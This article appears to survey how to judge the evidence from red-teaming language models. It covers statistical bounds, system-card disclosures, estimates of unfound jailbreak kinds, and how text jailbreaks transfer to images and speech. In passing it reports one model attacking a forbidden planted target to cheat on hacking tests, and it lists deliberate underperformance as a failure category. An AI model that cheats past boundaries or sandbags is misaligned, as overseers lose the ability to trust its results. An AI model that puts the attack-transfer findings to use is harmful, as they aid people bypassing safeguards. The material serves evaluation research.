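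If five independent campaigns of 100 prompts each find nothing, treating them as 500 trials gives an upper bound of 0.6 percent on the success rate, while treating them as five trials gives 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 percent. The second figure is the highest plausible chance that a sixth campaign of the same kind would succeed, so it is the more relevant one for somebody worried about a determined attacker.

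A single red-teaming campaign can provide far more evidence than a single prompt, although counting by campaign makes red-teaming look weak. If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, a clean result divides the odds that the system is unsafe by 9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same if unsafe systems failed on 0.1 percent of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05 percent. If q1 stays at 0.9 but q0 is 0.85, five clean campaigns together divide the odds by 7.6, which is less than one clean campaign does in the first case. A caption in the preprint puts the difference between these two cases at two orders of magnitude, but the preprint's own figures give a factor of only about five per campaign on the logarithmic scale that Kaur uses. All these values of q1 and q0 are illustrative, and Kaur did not measure them for any real red team.

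### Correlated prompts

Even the prompts in a fixed benchmark are not fully independent. Writers often base them on a limited number of templates, and a system that refuses one version of a request tends to refuse similar ones. Suppose 520 prompts consist of 52 families of ten, and the system always treats the members of a family alike. The test then amounts to 52 independent trials. A system that fails on 0.1 percent of families would pass every prompt 94.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent if all 520 prompts were independent and it failed on 0.1 percent of them.

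Real families fall between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry about as much information, as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within families, which is 0 for independent prompts and 1 for prompts that always fail or pass together. With families of ten and a ρ of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be worth about 274. With families of 25, they would be worth about 153. Testers have to measure ρ for their own prompts, since Angell and colleagues found that paraphrases of one request can differ by orders of magnitude in their chance of a harmful answer. The formula is also only an approximation, and Kaur advises against putting its result into the exact bound. A statistical model that includes the correlation is the better tool.

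Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how much information readers can lose when a developer doesn't state the unit of analysis. According to Kaur, the card reports that on 328 test prompts there were four cases in which the model gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating these as 4 failures in 328 independent prompts gives a rate of 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the rate per answer is closer to what users experience. The card does not give the number of harmful answers. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five answers was harmful, the total could be from 4 to 20, and the rate per answer from 0.24 to 1.2 percent. The card does say that about half the answers to one of the four prompts were harmful, so the failures were clustered.

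Even so, this is better than usual. Kaur's preliminary review covered nine documents published between 2023 and 2025 about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result in them came with exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none came with information about correlation.

### Positive controls

A clean result is not evidence that a fault is absent if the procedure would have missed it anyway. Testers can check this with a positive control, in which they run the same procedure on a system known to have the fault and record how often they find it. The share of attempts that find the fault is an estimate of q1. If eight out of ten independent teams find it, the estimate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 44 to 97 percent.

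Even if the procedure never broke an acceptable system, one clean campaign could divide the odds by at most 1/(1 − q1), which is 5 when q1 is 80 percent and 1.8 when it is 44 percent. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

Developers sometimes provide a control without labelling it as one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models worked on very hard hacking exercises and could cheat by attacking a second, forbidden target that OpenAI had planted in the surrounding test equipment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. Sol's result shows that the test can detect this kind of cheating. If Astra cheated as often as Sol and the runs were independent, the chance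 of seeing no attack in just five runs would be 0.446^5, or under 2 percent.

The test is therefore strong evidence that Astra differs from Sol in this situation. It is much weaker evidence that Astra never cheats, because a model that cheated once in 10,000 runs would almost certainly pass too. OpenAI notes that the test covers two planted services in unusually difficult exercises and does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

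FAR.AI's leaderboard has a similar built-in check, because the method that gave clean results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 broke Grok 4.5 hundreds of times. But this shows only that the method finds weaknesses like Grok's. A better-defended system may have weaknesses of a kind the method would miss even in Grok.

Controls can also make a procedure look more sensitive than it is if the target model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. The procedure would then find the fault in the control but miss it in the target, and the calculated ratio would overstate the evidence. Auditors can make the control more like the target by planting a known fault in a copy of the target model.

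The other half of the ratio, q0, is harder to measure because doing so requires a system everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur advises setting an upper limit on q0 and using that limit in the calculation. This understates the evidence, which is the safer error.

### What recent system cards disclose

Kaur proposes a template for reporting clean results in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its safety testing at release. The template has 22 fields for each category of harm. A developer would state what counted as a trial, how many trials and failures there were, how many answers the testers sampled per prompt, and how strongly the outcomes were correlated. The developer would then give q1 and the control that produced it, a value or limit for q0, and the strongest claim the numbers support. The template has no separate fields for the testers' hours, their access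 to the system, or the judge's error rates, though each can change a result substantially.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model with what it classes as critical hacking abilities, so the testing of its safeguards matters a great deal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks before the release and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. The section of the system card on their work covers some of what a reader would need to weigh that result:

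| What a reader needs | What OpenAI reports about the four organisations |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | Four organisations, with no number of separate campaigns |
| Counts | No qualifying jailbreak, with no number of attempts or of lesser jailbreaks |
| Hours | No figure |
| Access | A testing interface that showed testers which stage of the safeguards had blocked them |
| Judge | A check against OpenAI's policies, then a hacking benchmark to see whether the jailbroken model had kept its skill |
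| Control | No result for the same procedure on a system with a known weakness |

The number of campaigns, which is not given, makes the largest difference. If each organisation ran one independent campaign, four clean results put an upper bound of 53 percent on the chance that a fifth campaign would succeed. If they ran 100 independent campaigns between them, the bound is about 3 percent. OpenAI also tracked and repaired weaknesses during the testing period, so later attempts may have faced a different system from earlier ones.

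OpenAI discloses more about the amount of automated testing. One part used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard graphics chip, counting only the work of the model under attack. This figure measures effort rather than the number of trials, since an adaptive search that runs for thousands of hours may still be one trial. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations. The four organisations' clean result therefore does not mean that nobody broke Astra in testing.

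OpenAI's internal testers could also read the model's written reasoning and the confidential rules that its safeguards apply. This access should raise both q1 and q0, so a break by these testers is weaker evidence than one by an outsider with ordinary access, and a clean result is probably stronger evidence.

In tests of the models' own refusals, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Random variation is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, since about 20 independent prompts per model would usually be enough to detect it. The choice of prompts is a greater concern. According to the system card, OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts designed to break earlier models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse. Part of Astra's lead on such a test may come from the attackers having aimed at a different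 model. To check whether the improvement extends to other attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program that it had not used in Astra's training.

The card's most complete figures are for prompt injection, where it reports the number of attacks, the number of attempts allowed per scenario and another system's result on the same test. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario at 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for Sol. These figures still need a measure of correlation, because 1,810 attacks on a much smaller number of scenarios would not be 1,810 independent trials.

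Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later the same month. The executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) says that Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". It also says that the model's defences against hacking requests are about as robust as those of Claude Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic has temporarily widened the safety margin. If "critical" means what it does in Anthropic's draft severity scale, it is the highest of five levels, so the statement is compatible with any number of jailbreaks at the four lower levels. The statement gives no number of campaigns or hours, so a reader cannot calculate a bound from the summary alone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the outside organisations that tested the model before release, but does not say that either searched for jailbreaks.

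A reader also can't rank the two models by these clean results. OpenAI's criteria required a jailbreak to get past its policies while leaving the model's hacking skill largely intact, and Anthropic's statement covers only the critical level of its own scale. A jailbreak could meet OpenAI's criteria and still fall below that level. VentureBeat found the same difficulty in earlier system cards, where Anthropic reported the share of prompt injections its defences stopped and OpenAI reported a score for how well its models put the developer's instructions in the right order of priority.

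## How many kinds of failure remain unfound

A developer who has fixed every reported break still does not know how many kinds of failure the testers missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they survey a rainforest. They catch a sample of insects, sort them by species, and use the sample to estimate how many species they never caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing.

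Böhme studied fuzzing, in which one program feeds another millions of generated inputs and checks for crashes. He treats each input like a caught insect, whose species is what the input makes the program do, such as follow a particular path through the code. His main hypothesis is that the rare species testers have already found provide almost all the information about undiscovered ones. If many species have turned up only once, others probably remain undiscovered.

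### Sixty breaks of twenty kinds

Suppose testers collect 60 successful attacks on a chatbot and sort them into 20 kinds. Nine kinds occur once, four occur twice, and the other seven account for the remaining 43.

The Good–Turing estimator gives the chance that the next break will be of a new kind. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to Good's work with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, which Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of kinds seen once, f1, divided by the number of breaks, n:

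f1/n = 9/60 = 15 percent.

This works because a break picked at random from the 60 has a 9 in 60 chance of being of a kind not found among the other 59. A break that arrives after 59 others is therefore new about 15 percent of the time.

A second estimator, Chao1, gives a minimum for the total number of kinds. With S for the kinds found so far and f2 for those seen twice, it is

S + f1²/(2·f2) = 20 + 81/8, or about 30.

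At least ten kinds therefore probably remain unfound. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) explains why the statistician Anne Chao proposed only a minimum. The unseen 15 percent could belong to ten kinds or to ten thousand very rare ones, and the testers cannot tell which from the sample. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to music, points out that a minimum for the total also gives a maximum for the share already found. Here the testers have found at most about two thirds of the kinds.

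Neither estimate measures danger, since the most harmful kind of failure may be among those not yet found. The 15 percent is the chance that the next break, rather than the next attempt, reveals a new kind. If the 60 breaks took 6,000 independent attempts, the chance that one more attempt reveals a new kind is 9/6,000, or 0.15 percent.

Sixty breaks are also a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with N independent samples, the Good–Turing estimate has at least a 95 percent probability of being within 1/N + 2.42·√(ln 80/N) of the true value. For 60 breaks this margin is 67 percentage points, so the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 82 percent. Guaranteeing a margin of 5 points would take more than 10,000 breaks. The guarantee holds for every possible distribution, so the actual error is usually smaller, but 15 percent is still a rough figure.

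Forecasts of future discoveries are also reliable only over a limited range. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that a related method, the Good–Toulmin estimator, performs well until the sample has doubled and can become unstable after that. Sixty breaks might support a forecast about the next 60, but they would hardly support one about the thousands that attackers may find after release.

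With a single break, f1 and n are both 1, so the Good–Turing estimate is 1/1, or 100 percent. The next break could still be of the same kind, but the testers have no reason from the data to think they have covered any part of the space of failures. Chao1 gives a minimum of one kind, which the testers already knew. If a second break were of the same kind, the Good–Turing estimate would drop to 0/2, or zero, but two breaks are far too few to justify that estimate.

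### How the estimates held up in software

Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images, and found no crashes. The table shows how many paths AFL found and the totals calculated from Böhme's counts.

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths found | Chao1 estimate of all paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | about 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,090 | about 5,200 |
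| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | 5,408 |

After 24 hours AFL seemed to have found 98 percent of the paths, and Böhme suggests that a tester would probably stop there. But AFL went on to find about 300 more, although the estimate had implied that little more than 100 remained. The 12-hour estimate had been nearly 1,000 paths higher than the final one. Chao1 is a minimum only on average, so a particular estimate can exceed the true number.

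The Good–Turing estimate was 7 in a million per input after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after 24. Böhme treats it as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability, because a new kind of crash would also be a new species. He therefore qualifies Dijkstra's remark, arguing that testing can show the absence of bugs with a certain likelihood. That likelihood applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. A red team's estimate would likewise cover only the failures its methods could reach.

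Liyanage and colleagues examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. They could see no plateau in the amount of code covered in 31 of the programs. In 22, each tenfold increase in time uncovered roughly as much new code as the last. On real programs whose true maximum coverage was unknown, every estimator predicted a maximum that the fuzzers then exceeded.

### Testers who copy and learn

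Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that each observation is an independent draw from a distribution that stays the same. Red-teaming seldom meets this assumption. Suppose the testers share five of their nine one-off breaks in a group chat, and a colleague repeats each of the five once. There are now 65 breaks, with four kinds seen once and nine seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate falls from 15 to 6 percent, and Chao1 falls from about 30 kinds to 21. The estimated number of unfound kinds has therefore dropped from about ten to one, even though nobody has looked anywhere new.

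A bounty programme that pays only for the first report of each kind of failure distorts the count in the opposite direction. If nobody submits duplicates, every kind appears once and the Good–Turing estimate stays at 100 percent, however thorough the search. A team that stops at its first success reports the kind it found easiest to reach, so the sample contains few of the kinds that only a longer campaign would uncover.

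Testers also adapt by putting more effort into what has started to work. Greybox fuzzers, including AFL, similarly keep inputs that reach new code and generate variations of them. In Böhme's 2018 experiments on six programs, the estimates still had reasonably low bias, but there were exceptions. After ten minutes on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had covered 70.5 percent of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 percent, but coverage reached 83.3 percent.

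Later work was much less reassuring. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive testing systematically and substantially understate the remaining risk. The cause is adaptive bias, meaning that the chance of discovering a specific error rises during the campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the real risk that low. The same could happen to a red team that discovers a new way to disguise requests. The team can combine the disguise with all its older techniques, so an estimate made before the discovery would be based on a weaker search.

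Correcting for adaptation is difficult. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested three estimators for adaptive fuzzing on eight programs. One understated the chance of a new discovery by at least a factor of 100 on every program. The other two overstated it, by typical factors of about 70 and 33. An overestimate is safer for a tester deciding when to stop, but errors this large make the estimates much less precise than they appear.

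Lee and Böhme also consider cases where one run makes several discoveries. In one example, a single run of a program covers 23 pieces of code for the first time. Good–Turing then gives 23/1, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen only once, which gives 1/1. In non-adaptive fuzzing, this change cut the median error to a fifth. The same correction would suit tests of AI agents, where one long task can expose several kinds of failure. Testers would count the tasks that contain at least one kind of failure seen only once, instead of counting those kinds of failure.

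Researchers have also proposed waiting until adaptation matters less. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test whether estimates become reliable once the number of species seen once equals the number seen twice. They published the plan before they had results. By this rule, the red team that found nine kinds of failure once and four twice should keep going, and AFL should not have stopped after 24 hours, when it had found 95 paths once and 42 twice.

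### The choice of kinds

Even with a perfectly independent sample, the testers would have to decide what counts as a kind, and the estimates depend on that decision. If they sort their 60 breaks into six broad kinds, each with at least three breaks, the Good–Turing estimate is zero and Chao1 gives six, so the search looks complete. If they sort the same breaks by treating every differently worded exploit as its own kind, the Good–Turing estimate is 100 percent, and the version of Chao1 for samples with no repeats gives about 1,800 kinds.

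*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows this effect in text from language models. It groups texts by the words they share. When two texts must share at least half of their combined vocabulary to be grouped together, nearly every text forms its own group and the number of groups looks unlimited. Lowering the threshold to a quarter gives finite totals for the same data, from about 191 groups for one task to about 550 for another.

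The grouping should therefore depend on what the estimate is for. A developer planning repairs might group two breaks together if the same fix would stop both, while a regulator might group them by the harm they enable. Testers who choose the grouping before they see the breaks cannot adjust it afterwards to make their search look complete.

Few researchers have applied species estimates to language models, and most of that work is not about jailbreaks. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many distinct meanings a model's answers to a question can have. Under one simple model of how common each meaning is, ten answers would be expected to miss at least one meaning if there are more than four.

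*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) comes closer to the problem with a rule for how long a developer should audit a model on user interactions before the total probability of unseen misbehaviour is low enough. The rule assumes that the audited interactions are independent samples of how people will use the model, which is plausible for ordinary users but not for attackers who search for weaknesses. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives an upper limit on the probability of the most common unseen outcome instead of the total. The difference matters because the 15 percent in the example could consist of one fairly common kind of failure or many rare ones. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many kinds of jailbreak remain unfound in a language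 model.

### Searches that reward variety

Testers can also search specifically for kinds of failure they have not yet found. An automated attacker rewarded only for success tends to produce variations of a trick that already works. Two methods from 2024 were meant to prevent this. In Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues set up a grid with types of harm along one axis and styles of attack along the other. A language model altered existing prompts, and each cell kept the most effective prompt found for it, so the share of filled cells measured coverage. For its diverse red-teaming method, OpenAI had a model propose a wide range of goals, then trained an attacker with rewards both for achieving them and for differing from its earlier attempts.

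In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an attack program that must vary its prompts and look for failures across six categories, such as leaking data, misusing tools and deliberately underperforming. They tested it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 21 billion parameters. With the same number of queries, the program found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 12 for three human experts, 18 for a set of known attack templates and 23 for another automated method. Wei and colleagues say it also kept finding new vulnerabilities after the other methods had levelled off.

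They then removed or loosened one condition at a time:

| Version of the search | Vulnerabilities | New attack patterns | Categories with a failure | Variety of prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions, up to 1,000 prompts | 47 | 12 | 6 of 6 | 0.81 |
| No variety condition | 39 | 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.42 |
| No category condition | 44 | 10 | 2 of 6 | 0.78 |
| Up to 2,000 prompts | 49 | 12 | 6 of 6 | 0.82 |
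| No limit on prompts | 52 | 13 | 6 of 6 | 0.83 |

Without the category condition, the program found almost as many vulnerabilities, but all of them were in two categories. Many vulnerabilities can therefore come from a narrow part of the model's behaviour.

The full search also levelled off. Doubling the number of prompts added two vulnerabilities and no new attack patterns. That could mean the model has few failures left in these categories, or that this program cannot find the ones that remain. The human experts would likewise have been misled if they had taken their total of 12 as a count of the model's weaknesses.

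A score of six out of six shows less than it appears to, because a method covers a category by finding a single failure in it. By Wei and colleagues' counts, the attack templates and the other automated method also found at least one failure in every category. All three methods therefore have full coverage, even though one found 18 vulnerabilities and another found 47. Wei and colleagues also chose the categories in advance, so a failure that fits none of them cannot lower the score. Rainbow Teaming's grid has the same limitation.

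### Different words and different behaviour

Comparing the texts of prompts measures their variety without a list of categories. A program turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far apart the lists are. But this can reveal little about behaviour, because varied prompts can all expose the same few types of failure. The table shows that when Wei and colleagues dropped the category condition, the variety of the prompts fell only from 0.81 to 0.78, while the number of categories with a failure fell from six to two.

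Similar texts can also produce very different behaviour, as Angell and colleagues' paraphrases did. A search that discards a paraphrase as too close to the original could therefore miss a failure.

Comparing the model's answers works somewhat better, because the answers are part of the behaviour. Hajra and colleagues plotted 1,024 answers to each of three harmful requests and found that the harmful answers mostly formed clusters apart from the refusals, with some overlap. The distance between answers can therefore help separate compliance from refusal, but it is less helpful for telling one weakness from another, because a single exploit may produce both a phishing email and a recipe for a poison, which share almost no words.

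Testers can check whether a varied set of failures represents more of the unfound ones by training the model to avoid that set, then attacking it again. Hajra and colleagues did this with harmful answers collected in three ways. Attacks succeeded 24 percent of the time after training on answers their own method chose for their different meanings, 36 percent after training on randomly sampled answers, and 41 percent after training on answers from an older technique that encourages different wording. In these tests, varying the meaning of the answers made the repair work better than random sampling did, but varying the wording did not.

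## Whether a break in text carries over to images and speech

Hajra's and Wei's teams used only typed text to search for varied failures, but many current models also accept images and speech. A team that breaks a chatbot with text may have no time left to test it with images or speech.

"Carrying over" can mean several things. The same exploit might still work when someone reads it aloud or turns it into an image. A different exploit might reach the same harmful goal through an image or a recording. Or the model might respond differently to speech or images even when nobody is attacking it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, yet studies often mix them. For instance, Hughes and colleagues' random changes to text, images and audio are one class of attack rather than one exploit, since a change of pitch has no equivalent in typed text.

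### How a model takes in a picture or a recording

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. For typed text, it looks up one vector for each token. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts several types of input, processes sound. Software cuts the recording into short frames and measures the frequencies in each. A separate network, called an encoder, turns the frames into vectors of the same length as the text vectors. The language model then processes both kinds of vector in one sequence. Many models that accept images work similarly, with a vision encoder and a small connector network that fits the encoder's output to the language model.

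Developers typically train the encoder first and leave the language model unchanged, so that the encoder learns to produce vectors the language model can already use. If a spoken request leads to nearly the same internal state as a typed one, the model should give nearly the same answer, harmful or not. Chen and colleagues express this as a bound. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how much the internal states from spoken prompts differ from those from the same prompts typed. The probability of a harmful answer can differ between speech and text by at most √(D/2). With D at 0.02, the limit is 10 percentage points, so an exploit that works 80 percent of the time in text would work at least 70 percent of the time in speech. Once D reaches 2, the limit is 100 points, so the bound allows any difference.

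Some voice assistants transcribe speech and pass only the transcript to the language model. Any exploit that remains intact in the transcript will then work as it does in text.

A model that has learned to refuse typed requests may not refuse the same requests in a modality that its safety training left out. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested four safety datasets for training models that accept text, images and sound. Two contained only text and two paired text with images, and Pan and colleagues knew of no other types. Converting the existing data into more modalities helped only partly, because the same amount of training data helped less as the combinations of modalities grew more complex. A safeguard classifier that reads only text has a similar gap, because it cannot respond to a picture or a tone of voice.

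### Text exploits read aloud

Chen and colleagues tested whether the same exploit works in speech by having a speech program read aloud prompts from three established text attacks. They used 100 harmful requests and five models. The table gives the average harm score, from 0 to 1, which reflects how specifically and convincingly the answers helped with the request. It is not the share of attacks that succeeded.

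| Model | Persuasion, text / speech | Automated search, text / speech | Heavy formatting, text / speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.70 | 0.57 / 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.88 / 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.36 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.75 | 0.88 / 0.74 |
| InteractiveOmni | 0.83 / 0.35 | 0.94 / 0.33 | 0.68 / 0.21 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.69 |

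Without an exploit, no model scored above 0.09 in either modality, so most of the harm in speech came from exploits written for text. The spoken version scored lower than the written one in 14 of the 15 pairs, by anywhere from 0.01 to 0.61. Even so, the persuasion prompts averaged 0.70 in speech, while the best of four attacks designed for audio averaged 0.62.

The bound fits these results. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Chen and colleagues estimated D at 0.02 for the persuasion prompts and 0.22 for the automated ones, which limited the loss to 0.10 and 0.33. The actual losses were 0.09 and 0.25. For the formatted prompts, D was 3.33 and the bound gave no limit. On InteractiveOmni, D was above 3 for all three attacks, and each lost around half a point or more. But estimating D requires access to the model's internals, so the bound is little help to someone attacking a commercial product.

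A low harm score in speech doesn't necessarily mean better safeguards. InteractiveOmni avoided the standard refusal phrases in 92 percent of its answers to the spoken formatted prompts, yet scored only 0.21 for harm. Reading a prompt aloud destroys its layout, so the model may have tried to help without understanding what it was asked. To address this, Pan and colleagues first ask the model to describe the input, and count a response only if the description is correct.

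### Images that broke one model and not the next

An attacker can adjust every pixel of an image until a model complies. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested whether such images also work on other models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). They used more than 40 open models that take images and text, and optimised images against 30 of them one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, usually across many harmful requests, but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Images optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

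Images transferred only between models that were nearly identical. When models started from the same network and differed only in some added training data, an image made for one raised the others' harm score from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The score on the model under attack was 87.5 percent. An image also kept some of its effect on later training checkpoints of the same model, though little remained after two more passes through the data. An image made by attacking eight close relatives of a target together transferred strongly to most targets, but not to one whose developers had trained the connector in a separate stage.

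These experiments concern transfer between models, not from text to images within one model. They still matter to someone who tests only text, because the images broke every model attacked, whether or not its language model had received safety training. Good behaviour in text did not protect a model from image attacks by someone with access to the weights.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the failures. Suppose two models give identical answers to everything, but the internal numbers of one are a random rotation of the other's. A typed exploit works equally well on both. If an attacker instead shifts the first model's internal numbers in the direction that damages it most, the average size of the same shift's effect on the second model is about √(2/(πH)) of the original, where H is the number of dimensions. For H = 4,096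 that is 1.2 percent, and the effect is as likely to help the defender as the attacker.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, but their experiments are consistent with the idea. Text exploits optimised against two image-and-text models succeeded on up to 100 percent of requests to some of the other 14 models and on none to others. Image attacks behaved more like internal shifts, because each model's connector represents pictures in its own way. When the team optimised the connector's output vectors instead of the pixels, the attacks did transfer.

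By 2026 the 2024 result no longer held in general. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, optimised one image against a single open model, using a method that depended less on that model's peculiarities. On five other open models, the image and its accompanying text raised the average success rate on AdvBench from 6 percent without an attack to 52 percent. On four of the five, the text alone raised the rate from about 6 to 25 percent, and adding the image brought it to 58 percent.

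Transfer to commercial models was weaker. The success rate rose from 26 to 39 percent on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28 to 42 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6 to 16 percent on Claude 3 Haiku, all small models that their developers have since replaced. Judging by the percentages, each model probably received about 50 requests, so Claude's rise would be from three successes to eight. Cui and colleagues also left out the most harmful requests.

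### The same goal by another route

Changing the modality can make an attack stronger or weaker, depending on the model. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) moved entire harmful instructions into images without changing their meaning. Averaged over 13 kinds of harm, the success rate rose by 3.7 percentage points for Qwen models, 7.9 for InternVL and 9.3 for LLaVA. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) instead added a harmless image to an adversarial text prompt. It reports that the success rate fell from 30 to 9 percent on GPT-4o, rose from 31 to 47 percent on Qwen VL Plus, and hardly changed on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across the eight models it tested, the average was 35 percent for text alone and 31 percent with the image.

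The effect of speech also varies between models. According to *Now You Hear Me* (2026), audio raised the attack success rate on OpenAI's models by about ten percentage points on average, while Qwen2.5-Omni remained more vulnerable to text than to audio.

*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) directly compares text, images and speech, though its attacks were meant to cause wrong answers, not harmful ones. The attacker tried to push models towards the same wrong answer by each route. For questions about what a video showed, this worked on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 59 percent of the time with typed text, 50 percent with text inside the picture and 24 percent with speech. In a second set of questions, typed text was also the strongest route against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but text inside the picture was strongest against Gemini 3.7 Flash. A tester therefore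 could not work out from the typed results alone which other route to worry about, even among one developer's models.

Some figures compare different attacks as well as different modalities. *Beyond Text* (2025) reports that, for some models, harmful requests never succeeded in text, but the same content succeeded 74 percent of the time through images or audio. The text requests were plain, while the image and audio attacks included techniques for disguising a request. The result shows that an attacker may still achieve a harmful goal after a plain typed request fails, but it does not show that models are more vulnerable through images or audio than through text when the attacks are equally skilled.

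Pan and colleagues kept the requests more comparable. They converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms each and counted success only where the model understood the input. The results for five of their 11 models were:

| Model | One modality | Two modalities | Sound, visuals and text together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
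| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |

The first column averages results for text, images, video and audio, each used alone. VITA-1.5 was slightly safer than Gemini 3 Pro on that average but gave harmful answers more often on both kinds of combination. Gemini 3 Pro also did worse than its predecessor on combinations, although the two were about equal on single modalities.

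### Speech without an attack

The survey *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025) reported that audio models often accepted spoken requests they would refuse in text. For openly harmful requests, this gap seems much smaller in more recent models. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on matched typed and spoken requests in English and Chinese. Without a jailbreak, the open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91 percent of harmful requests, and speech made little difference. Gemini 3 Pro refused more of the spoken English requests (92.1 percent) than the typed ones (82.5 percent).

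Protection of secrets in text did not always carry over to speech. When a request to repeat, format or save information contained an account number, a password-like key or something similar, Gemini 3 Pro repeated the secret in 24 percent of typed cases and 78 percent of spoken ones. The rate rose to 81 percent when the speech had varied accents and background noise. Qwen3-Omni repeated the secret in 73 percent of typed cases and 70 percent of spoken ones. These differences appeared without any exploit, so a researcher who tested only attacks on Gemini's speech might blame the exploit for a weakness that was already there.

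Once the researchers added jailbreaks, refusals fell further in text than in speech. Wang and colleagues think the models had a stronger tendency to help in text, where their unsafe answers tended to be longer and more detailed. Testing these jailbreaks only in text would have overstated the problem in speech, but testing secrets in Gemini 3 Pro only in text would have greatly understated it.

### When each part is harmless

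Some failures cannot appear in a text-only test because the text is harmless on its own. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of someone standing at the edge of a high roof, paired with a question that sounds like a wish for a fresh start. Together they suggest a risk of suicide. The paper's instructions for writing such examples require the question to look innocent to anyone who has not seen the image.

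Filters often miss these combinations. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested detection on sets of images that were each harmless but unsafe as a group. Four commercial moderation tools caught between 10 and 30 percent of the unsafe sets when they received the images joined into one. General models caught more, with 59 percent for GPT-5.4, 64 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini also flagged about 10 percent of the safe sets, compared with 3.5 percent for OpenAI's moderation tool.

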